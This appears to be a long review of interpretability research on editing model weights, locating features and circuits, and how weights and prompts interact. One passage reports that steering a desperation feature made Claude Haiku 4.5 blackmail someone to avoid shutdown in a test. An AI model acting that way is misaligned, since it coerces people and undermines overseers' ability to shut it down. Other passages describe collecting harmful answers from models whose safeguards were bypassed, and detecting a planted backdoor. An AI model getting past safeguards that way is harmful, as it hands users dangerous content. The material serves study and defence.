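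Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. For each edit, they measured how much the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, tracing results had a slightly negative correlation with edit success (−0.13), whereas a good guide would have a positive one. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

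ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, and for other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In all of these tests, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation.

One explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows which activations carry the information when the model runs, but not which weights are best to change.

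### What later studies found about location

Knowing what a layer does may be more useful for editing than knowing how strongly it affects the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied how three language models recall which sport an athlete plays. Some MLP layers look up the sport when the model reads the athlete's name, and later components turn it into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to select the later components. If an edit changes only those, the original fact remains in the model and may still appear in other outputs.

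Guo and colleagues fine-tuned selected components to make models name the wrong sport for athletes. They then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the other facts after edits to components selected by causal tracing, and about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, but they had little advantage when the edit reassigned every player of one sport to golf.

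This supports using knowledge of the algorithm, here a lookup followed by extraction, to guide edits. It also qualifies the result of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer, not whether the old fact could be recovered.

Researchers also use edits to check whether they have located a behaviour correctly, but a successful edit is weak evidence that they have. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. A standard edit worked much better at these heads than at random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five could each be edited alone to make the model about as truthful as fine-tuning all the heads did.

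How well tracing predicts which layers can be edited successfully also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing results with editing success across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other.

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) found a similar split for the habit of asking a clarifying question when a request is already clear. In all five models, changing the activations along one direction at the right layer turned 72 to 100 per cent of the needless questions into correct actions. They then tried to make the change permanent with a LoRA confined to the layers they had identified. This reliably beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same data in one model, did worse in three, and gave results that varied between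 runs in the fifth. The rule they wrote in advance to predict which models would benefit failed on new models, as did a revised version.

### Edits written by AI models

In 2026, researchers began asking frontier AI models to edit the weights of smaller ones directly, without gradients. In the best-known example, GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra could read the weights and run the model 50 times. It changed 64 columns in each of two MLP output matrices:

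W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Here W contains the chosen columns and u is a unit vector in the residual stream. If these neurons wrote 1 unit along u before the edit, they now write −5. The model's reported score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) added the comparisons with fine-tuning and random positions that this experiment lacked. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, fine-tuning 1,398 weights with large gradients raised the score from 15.4 to 42.9 per cent, while fine-tuning 1,398 random weights gave 16.3 per cent. But with 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, random positions worked almost as well as chosen ones, so the success of an edit that size is weak evidence that it was made in the right place.

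The fine-tuned edits did better than Astra's with limits of up to 16,000 tokens, but Astra's did better when the model could think for longer. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1 per cent in Syed's test, compared with about 46 per cent for the fine-tuned edits. Combining it with a half-strength version of Syed's larger edit gave 62.2 per cent. Reading and probing the network had therefore produced an improvement that this kind of fine-tuning had not.

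Both edits mainly help the model finish. *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit. An agent's edits to a document-reading model changed how the model wrote, but none gave it the missing ability to read Arabic handwriting.

People who can read an edit may also be able to see where it will fail. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave frontier models 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, and asked them to write the task into a smaller model's weights. The runs that Claude Fable 5.1 finished averaged 88.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as LoRA, and typically changed only 8,512 parameters. Many of the edits used a few neurons that detect the prompt's format and then add a vector for the task.

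As expected, the detector missed prompts in another format. When the researchers reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a small fine-tuned edit. Setting the editor to cover four wordings raised average accuracy across them from 32 to 78 per cent, but the typical edit then changed about 8.7 million numbers.

### Predicting which features will steer a model

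Before editing a feature, a researcher needs to know whether it affects the behaviour or merely accompanies it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two transcoder features that respond to the word "green" and promote it as the next word. Both are active when the model answers a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

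The two features have different effects because they connect to different later features. The one that changes the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one for the word "green". The other connects to features for hex codes, the numbers that specify colours in web pages. The researchers concluded that this second feature should matter for a question about green's hex code. Suppressing it on that question changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

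They then tested this on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and a random order would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Activating text and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
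| Activating text and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped, but even the best score ranks the right feature only about second in a group of four. Like the reweighted connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these connections depend on data as well as the weights.

Anthropic also applied the method to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model normally refuses to use blackmail in a test where it could do so to avoid being shut down. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that feature, but not the others, made the model use blackmail.

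These experiments do a little more than locate a behaviour, because the connections led to correct predictions about new prompts. Like an attribution graph, though, they do not explain how the model computes its decision. The researchers changed activations while the model was running, so they did not test whether the connections can guide an edit to the weights.

### The weights behind harmful answers

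A small set of weights can be essential to a broad behaviour even when nobody knows what the weights compute. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, showed this for answers to harmful requests. They collected such answers from models whose safeguards they had bypassed, and gave each weight a score:

score = weight × gradient of the loss on the harmful answer

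The score estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers. This held even when the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer or disabled its ability to refuse. Removing weights chosen using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech. Removing random weights of similar size, or the next weights in the ranking, did not have this effect. The same method could not remove factual knowledge as cleanly.

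Most general abilities changed little, but the pruned models became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

The separation was clearest in safety-trained models. Across checkpoints of one model, the researchers could reduce harmful answers without relying on refusals only after the model had learned from preferences between good and bad answers. This suggests that training had concentrated the behaviour in fewer weights, so the method might work less well on behaviours that training has not concentrated in this way.

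Orgad and colleagues describe these weights as necessary but not sufficient. The model would stop working if they kept only these weights, so the set is not a complete circuit. The score identifies weights that matter for examples the researchers already have, but it doesn't reveal the algorithm. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that this approach requires knowing the behaviour in advance.

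Much of the ability remained after pruning. Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, although some of these answers had the right form but no usable content. Orgad and colleagues therefore present the results as "insight rather than a deployable defense".

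## Behaviour that depends on the data as well as the weights

Some edits failed on reworded prompts because the effect of an edited weight depends on the prompt, even though the weight itself stays the same. Which trained weights influence the output also depends on the input. In a transformer, this is mainly because of the nonlinearity in the MLP layers and the softmax in the attention layers.

### Switches and competition

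As in the contrast detector, a ReLU neuron affects the output only on inputs that switch it on. A layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons has 2^1,024 (about 10^308) possible on/off combinations, although many may never occur.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, in *Weight-based interpretability*, call this dependence on the input the main obstacle to understanding models from their weights, because a slight change in the input can switch a neuron on. The problem disappears for any single input. *TensorLens* (2026) shows how to write an entire transformer as one linear operator, but the operator depends on the input, so researchers have to recompute it for each text.

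In an attention layer, tokens compete, as they did in the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, and the effect can be large. Suppose one token has an attention score of 5 and twenty others have a score of 0. Softmax gives the first token e^5/(e^5 + 20), or 148/168, which is 88 per cent of the attention. Other tokens can take most of that away:

| Other tokens in the text | Share of the token that scores 5 |
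|---|---|
| Twenty that score 0 | 88% |
| Twenty that score 0 and one that scores 8 | 4.7% |
| 2,000 that score 0 | 6.9% |

The weights are the same in every row, and the token's own score is always 5. In the second row, the head copies almost entirely from the new token. In the third, the text is longer.

### Layers without switches

One response is to build networks without ReLUs. A bilinear layer multiplies its input by two matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results together, entry by entry:

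g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

A third matrix turns g(x) into the layer's output. Many current language models use a similar layer, SwiGLU, which also applies a nonlinear function to one of the two results.

Every output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. For example, a single unit can measure contrast if W and V both have a weight of 1 on the left pixel and −1 on the right. It computes (left − right)², which is 9 for both (5, 2) and (2, 5) and 0 for (4, 4). The weights on the pairs form an interaction matrix:

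| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −1 |
| Right | −1 | 1 |

This matrix describes the unit on every input, with no separate cases for neurons that are on or off. Its eigenvectors describe the unit more simply. The direction (1, −1), the difference between the pixels, has an eigenvalue of 2. The direction (1, 1), their overall brightness, has an eigenvalue of 0, so it has no effect.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to trained networks. In a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of each digit's eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different places, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Retraining the network produced similar main eigenvectors, and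 keeping only a handful of them hardly reduced its accuracy.

Pearce and colleagues also used the weights to predict failures. They saw that a network trained without added noise relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network, they designed patterns of edge pixels that made it mistake other digits for a chosen one. This is good evidence that people can predict a network's behaviour on unusual inputs from its weights, at least when the network has a single bilinear layer.

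They then looked at a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One feature promotes words such as "good" and "safe". According to the interaction matrix, it turns on when a negation such as "not" coincides with features that promote negative words, and neither is enough alone. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The researchers picked this circuit because it was clear, and they needed sparse autoencoders, trained on text, to find its input and output features. The weights show what condition turns the feature on, but whether that condition is met depends on the text.

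Small models seem to perform only slightly worse with bilinear layers. In one comparison of models with about 30 million parameters, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6 per cent less data, but the two did equally well for the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted the existing model TinyLlama-1.1B by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training. Its loss was about 0.05 nats higher than without the conversion, and the gap was still closing when they stopped. But *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers lag behind SwiGLU in some settings, and proposes a substitute meant to keep their readable structure.

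Tokens still compete for attention after the ReLU is removed, so Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, also replaced softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns. The resulting attention weights need not add up to one, so an extra token does not reduce the attention to the others. With about 500 million parameters, this variant needed roughly 4 per cent more data to reach the same loss, but smaller versions did much worse. Riggs estimates that the new attention is somewhere between 15 per cent less efficient than softmax and 10 per cent more efficient. It is less expressive than softmax, and nobody has shown how it performs at the scale of leading models.

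### A feature that seemed to depend on position

Ordinary transformers still have both obstacles, which can mislead a reader, as in the one-layer model of Turner, Wu and Batson. One of the model's transcoder features fires strongly on newlines and weakly on some other whitespace. The feature's 50 strongest activations all come from repeated declarations in computer code.

The feature's largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it detects how far into a document a token is. The newline token's weight is positive but small, and many inputs have larger ones. Other whitespace tokens have the most negative weights, although the feature sometimes fires on them.

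The position weights were almost irrelevant. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. When Turner, Wu and Batson plotted one against the other over 271 stretches of text, the slope was −0.993. Their sum never exceeded about 30 per cent of the amount required for the feature to fire. A reader who looked only at the direct weights would miss the cancellation, because the contribution through attention depends on where the heads attend.

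Whether the feature fires depends partly on attention to tokens that are typical of code, such as "public" and ");". Both newlines and other whitespace attend to these tokens, but other whitespace has negative direct weights, so it needs much more input from attention. Suppose the feature fires above 5 and attention to surrounding code adds 6. The feature then fires on a newline with a direct weight of 0.2, where the total is 6.2, but not on a tab with a direct weight of −3, where the total is 3. In ordinary prose, where attention might add only 1, it fires on neither.

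The weights contain all of this, and the researchers state their final account in terms of weights, but they needed text to find it. They ranked the weights by effectiveness, which they measure on data, and the newline and whitespace weights moved to the top. The misleading position weights are also a different problem from interference weights, because each has a substantial effect on the feature, but another path happens to undo that effect.

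### Describing features without a dataset

Some features depend much less on context, and the weights can be enough to describe them. WeightLens, the method of Golimblevskaia and colleagues, starts with tokens whose weights to a feature are statistical outliers. It then adds tokens from the descriptions of earlier features that connect unusually strongly to that feature. Checking these candidate tokens requires running the model but doesn't require a dataset.

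Researchers compared WeightLens's descriptions with ones based on the texts that activate each feature most, using about 250 features per layer. WeightLens did as well or better on two measures: whether a description is clear enough for a language model to write text that activates the feature, and whether the feature responds more to such text than to random text. It did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on text that does not match the description. The features also responded to contexts that a list of tokens leaves out.

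WeightLens left many features without a description because no candidate token passed the check. It described 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. In the two newer models, the share was lowest in the middle layers. The conventional method also gave poor descriptions of the features that WeightLens could not describe, so collecting text that activates these features is not enough to describe them well.

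A companion method, CircuitLens, uses text to trace which earlier tokens reach a feature through attention. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on seemingly random nouns. When the researchers kept only the tokens that contributed through attention, they found that each noun referred to something already mentioned or came with a word such as "the", "this" or "former". CircuitLens worked best with the larger of two datasets, which had 2.3 billion tokens. Combining its results with those of WeightLens made the descriptions depend less on the choice of dataset.

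### Attention measured with and without text

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the same interactions in both ways. They decomposed their four-layer language model with VPD, which gave separate components for the query and key matrices. Each query-key pair of components contributes to the attention scores.

The *static interaction strength* of a pair measures how well the two components line up in a given head when the tokens are a given distance apart. It comes from the weights except for its sign, which Bushnaq and colleagues take from each component's average reading on text where that component matters. The *data-dependent interaction strength* multiplies the alignment by the query component's reading at the current token and the key component's reading at the earlier one. If the alignment is 1.5 and the readings are 3 and 2, the pair adds 9 to the attention score. If the key component's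 reading is 0, the pair adds nothing, however strong the static interaction is.

The two measures agree when both components are almost always in use. For example, one pair has a strong static interaction at short distances in several heads, which suggests that it makes the model attend to recent tokens. Its components matter on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens. When the researchers ablated the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, as expected from the weights.

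The weights are a poorer guide when a component is used only some of the time. The same query component also interacts with a key component for punctuation, newlines and a few common words. Their static interaction extends over longer distances and appears in almost every head. But the key component matters on only 16 per cent of tokens, so the interaction has little or no effect on the rest.

The difference is clearest for a query component that responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is strongly active on most of these verbs but usually affects the output only when they follow "it", "there" or "here". In "she is", the component is active but no key matches it. The static measure identified the two key components it interacts with, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". The researchers needed text to see when the interaction occurs, and they found that it sometimes occurs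 in error, as when a verb late in a passage attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Even the data-dependent measure does not give a token's final share of attention. A pair that adds 9 to one token's score may have little effect if other pairs add 12 to another token's score.

### Tasks that the prompt defines

In all these examples, the input selects among behaviours that training put into the weights. A prompt can also define a behaviour that did not appear in the model's training. Through in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

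Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and then a new sentence to label. Nothing in training could have taught the models what these labels mean. When the researchers exchanged the two labels throughout the prompt, the preferred answer changed as well. They found the same mechanism in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters:

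1. Attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the residual stream at its label. The label's position then holds both the class and the label.
2. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in the upper layers look for labels whose stored class matches it, and copy them.
3. A signal from early layers indicates whether any label has appeared more than once. If none has, the copying heads attend mostly to the very beginning of the prompt and copy nothing useful.

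In the last step, the repetition signal lowers the attention score of the first position. Because tokens share a fixed total of attention, this leaves more for the labels. In the second row of the table above, lowering the score of 8 to 2 would raise the other token's share from 4.7 to 84 per cent.

An auditor who found this circuit in the weights would know that the model can look up labels by class. But the circuit does not determine whether a complaint about cold soup gets the label "foo" or "bar", because that rule is in the prompt. Similarly, someone could understand all the source code of a program that runs other programs and still not know what the next one will do.

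*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar split between weights and prompt for abstract patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. More examples in the prompt strengthened the signal through a circuit that already existed in the weights. The paper limits this conclusion to the family of tasks it studied, but the result gives some reason to hope that the mechanisms for learning from prompts can be found in advance, even though the tasks themselves can't be.

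Context can even act as if it were a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a transformer block gives the same output with a context as it would without one, if its MLP weights changed by a low-rank matrix. The simplest case takes one line of algebra. Suppose the MLP's first matrix W receives the vector a without the context and a + d with it. Then

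W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ/‖a‖²) a

The added matrix has rank one, like the edits in the previous section. If W is the row (1, 2), a is (1, 0) and d is (0, 1), the changed row is (3, 2) and both sides equal 3. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and tests it on transformers with several layers.

The equation holds for any context, including nonsense, so it does not explain how a model learns a task. The change also depends on a, and therefore on the token the model is processing, so it is not one lasting edit. But the equation does show why an audit of the stored weights can be incomplete, because for a given token, a prompt can have exactly the same effect on a block as a weight edit that the auditor never saw.

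### Weights with a description of the inputs

This evidence supports the claim that one cannot predict from the weights alone which circuits a network will use. The labelling circuit gives opposite answers to the same sentence under two prompts, and one cannot predict from the weights which prompt a user will write.

A separate claim is that the weights can show this when combined with a description of the inputs. If the description lists every input, the claim is true but of little use, since researchers could run the network on the whole list. A shorter description can also be enough. For the contrast detector, knowing that the left pixel is always brighter lets researchers prove from the weights that neuron B never fires and that the output is left minus right.

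In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) do something similar for larger networks without ReLUs or softmax. They calculate from the weights how similar two networks are, and prove that the result equals the average agreement between their outputs when the inputs follow a normal distribution. They call the measure data-free, but the normal distribution is an assumption about the inputs.

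They tested it on a classifier of house-number digits. Partway through training, they added a backdoor that made the network answer 9 whenever an image contained a small black diamond. They then measured how sharply each method separated versions of the network from before and after the change:

| Method of comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
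| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| New measure, whole network | 0.24 |
| New measure, output for 9 only | 0.43 |

The new measure detected the change and located it in the right output without using an image of the diamond. Comparing outputs worked better, but only for someone who already knew the trigger. The method also needed versions of the network from before the backdoor, which an auditor may not have. The measure averages over a normal distribution, which real images do not follow. Averaging this way helps reveal mechanisms that ordinary images never activate, but the result may not reflect how the network behaves in use.

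For ordinary language models, the best results so far cover narrow types of input. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for how much attention the copying heads give to matching labels, given the number of examples. With its constants fitted on prompts with twelve examples, the formula correctly predicted attention on prompts with one example per class but failed on longer prompts. In the formula, each additional matching label attracted more attention, whereas each head actually had a roughly fixed amount to divide among the labels. The failure came from this account of the heads, since the description of the inputs included the number of examples and was adequate.

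Describing everything people might type is much harder. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* lists a version of this as an open problem. Its methods need inputs that follow a known formula, and nobody has extended them to inputs available only as samples. Natural text comes only as samples, so researchers describe a language model's inputs with a sample of text. This description misses any inputs that aren't in the sample.

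## Computation spread over many parts

Even with well-chosen inputs, researchers can misjudge a component if they ablate it alone. When another component does the same job, the output hardly changes, and the removed component looks useless.

### When removing one part changes nothing

Suppose a network outputs the larger of two values, max(a, b), and both are 4 on some input. Without a, the output is max(0, 4), which is still 4. The same happens without b. Single ablations therefore rate both parts as useless, although the output falls to 0 when both are gone. A sum and a minimum behave differently:

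| Output when a = b = 4 | Intact | Without a | Without b | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| a + b | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two individual effects add up to the joint effect only in the second row. They add up to 0 instead of 4 in the first row, and to 8 instead of 4 in the third.

The rows correspond to the OR, ADDER and AND gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). The paper attributes circuits that omit key mechanisms and vary between runs to undetected OR gates. It proposes combining noising, which disrupts one part of an intact network, with denoising, which restores one part of a disrupted network. When a and b are both missing, restoring either one raises the maximum from 0 to 4, so denoising detects parts that noising misses. Restoring only one leaves the minimum at 0, so noising is the better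 test for the minimum.

A backup can also be inactive until another part fails. A network could compute the same maximum as a + ReLU(b − a). If a is 5 and b is 4, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so ablating the ReLU changes nothing. But if a is ablated to 0, the ReLU outputs 4. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this preemption, and notes that simple ablations cannot find the second cause until the first is removed. In this small network, the backup is visible in the weights, because the ReLU unit has a weight of 1 from b and −1 from a.

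### Backup heads in GPT-2

The first known case in a language model came from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, so the right name was about 35 times as likely in a typical sentence.

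Ablating all three name movers reduced this lead by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over their function. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of them behaved much like name movers, while others attended to both names equally or to the wrong one. The researchers guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

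Comparing the circuit's performance with the model's did not reveal the backups. A simpler circuit without them, and without two heads that lower the right name's logit, came within 0.1 of the model's average lead, while the full circuit came only within 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the circuit with the model after removing the same heads from both. If the circuit lacks a backup, the model will keep working after a removal that makes the circuit fail. The two stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole classes such as the name movers. But a search that added heads one at a time to build the most damaging set found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original lead, which showed that even the 26-head circuit was incomplete.

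Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and later work found several causes. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two heads that lower the right name's logit account for 39 per cent of it in this task. Unlike the backup heads, they normally suppress what the model is about to predict, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in models of various families and sizes on ordinary training text. The compensation was imperfect, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overcorrected. Part of it came from the final layer normalisation, which changes how much the remaining components affect the output after an ablation.

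### Finding backups before they are needed

Trying every combination of heads is not feasible. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 10,296 possible pairs. The name movers and backups together number 11, and there are about 10^16 possible sets of that size.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablate each head only twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers. They then rank the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, which is below chance.

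Their measurements also show that ablating components one at a time can underestimate their combined effect. Removing the three name movers changed the model's lead by 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57 on their prompts. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the 11 individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated. The proof does not cover the weights, so someone reading them might still see the difference, as with the ReLU unit above. The method requires the researcher to know which components to remove first. An auditor searching for an unknown behaviour would not have that information.

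Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating parts already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation ends this opposition rather than switching the parts on. Suppose a part contributes 1 − 3λ to the right answer's score, where λ is 1 when an earlier neuron carries its normal signal and 0 when ablation makes that signal neutral. The part contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 after the ablation. It appears to have switched on, although the same formula gives its contribution in both cases.

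The researchers tested this on four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons' signals to several levels between normal and fully reversed, and measured how 81 later parts responded. The contributions of 68 parts changed roughly linearly with the signal; 52 of these counteracted the signal and 16 passed it on. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded roughly linearly, and all seven counteracted the signal.

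Parts tended to respond more strongly when their input weights lined up more closely with the neuron's output direction, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This is encouraging for static analysis because it would help an editor anticipate which parts might counteract a change. However, the alignment predicts only the relative strength of the responses, not whether they help or oppose the change. Ahmad and colleagues also chose parts that visibly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so parts with less obvious effects may behave differently.

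### What nested brackets prove about single parts

A single part can also mislead for reasons other than redundancy. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved limits on interpreting one attention pattern or one weight matrix at a time. They studied transformers that predict the next bracket in sequences with several types of bracket, nested up to a fixed depth. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not.

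The textbook method for matching brackets uses a stack: the program adds each opening bracket to a list and removes the latest one when it finds the matching closing bracket. The last bracket on the list determines which closing bracket can come next. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, so these heads seemed to implement a stack.

Wen and colleagues showed that a transformer can track nested brackets without an attention pattern that reflects them. Suppose the first layer has worked out the type and depth of every bracket, and the second layer has a separate direction for each combination. An opening bracket adds 1 along its direction, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1. In "[()", the two round brackets cancel, which leaves only the square one, so the next closing bracket has to be "]". Because matched brackets cancel,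 the head can find the open ones while attending equally to every token, and its attention pattern then shows nothing related to brackets.

The main theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, and in which every bracket contributes to the second layer's output. It shows that such a network can predict optimally at every length only if matched pairs cancel. The proof inserts more and more copies of one matched pair into a sequence, which should not change which bracket has to close next. If each pair left even a small remainder, the remainders from enough copies would outweigh the signal from the bracket that has to close, and layer normalisation would then erase that signal. Cancellation is also sufficient if the bracket representations are distinct enough and the MLP that follows is large enough.

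Trained networks also used many different attention patterns. With two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting, all the networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. Patterns from networks trained from different random starts differed by about 2.2 on average, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. Fixing a simple first layer reduced the difference to 0.24 in one version of the setup, so architecture can make solutions more alike.

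An attention pattern can also look meaningful but be irrelevant. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to copy its input, and some of its heads attended only to closing brackets. Attending to brackets doesn't help with copying, because the network can copy each token by passing it along the residual stream.

Their result about weight matrices starts from a large transformer with random weights. Setting some of those weights to zero can, with high probability, make it approximate any given smaller transformer. The large transformer has spare layers that only pass information on, and these can be at any depth. Two networks that do different things can therefore share any one chosen matrix, so inspecting that matrix alone cannot show which network it came from.

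This theorem shows that such pairs of networks exist, but not that training produces them, and it does not apply to methods that read the whole network. The cancellation requirement itself involves several matrices together, and it proved useful. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, networks that came closer to cancelling matched pairs tended to make fewer errors, and training that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy. Wen and colleagues say their results do not contradict research on circuits, which can still explain how a particular model works.

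### One job across several attention heads

VPD splits all of a model's weight matrices into components at once, without assuming that each attention head has its own job. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to study the second attention layer of their four-layer language model. One head there gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would usually call it the previous-token head. But several other heads in the layer also attend strongly to recent tokens.

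VPD found 15 query components and 48 key components in this layer, and each spans more than one head. One query–key pair accounts for the attention to recent tokens in several heads. This is why ablating the pair's query component, as described in the previous section, weakened that attention in all of them.

These heads share a rule for where to attend, but they do not seem to carry the same information. Each head can copy only a limited number of dimensions from one position to another, and most of these heads read largely different parts of the residual stream. Using several heads may therefore let the model copy more about a recent token than one head could, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe the evidence for this as weak. If each head does add information the others lack, the heads are closer to the sum in the first table than to the maximum.

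A single head can also have more than one function. The same query component pairs with a second key component, the one for punctuation. Through this pairing, one head attends to punctuation many tokens back, while another attends to it only just before the current token.

### Fourteen components or 158

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the same model closes an angle bracket. After "< u , v", it gives ">" a probability of 55 per cent. They looked for a small set of components that could make this prediction, and found that 14 were enough when all the others were off. Those 14 fail completely under adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser chooses the levels of the other components. They needed 158 components to make the prediction under that test.

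The larger account gives a rough picture of the steps involved. The second attention layer copies information about "<" to the position of "v", partly through the pair that attends to recent tokens. This information helps to trigger a query in the third attention layer that looks specifically for opening marks such as brackets. The MLP layers after that favour ">" over other closing marks. Two MLP components contribute most directly:

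| Components removed from the intact model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| One in the third MLP layer | 24.3% |
| One in the fourth MLP layer | 15.8% |
| Both | 4.6% |

These two effects nearly add up in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The individual removals lower the log-odds by 1.32 and 1.86, and the joint removal lowers them by 3.22, so for this pair, single ablations predict the joint effect fairly well. With both removed, the model shifts its prediction to other closing marks such as ")", so it still detects that something is open but no longer identifies which mark opened it.

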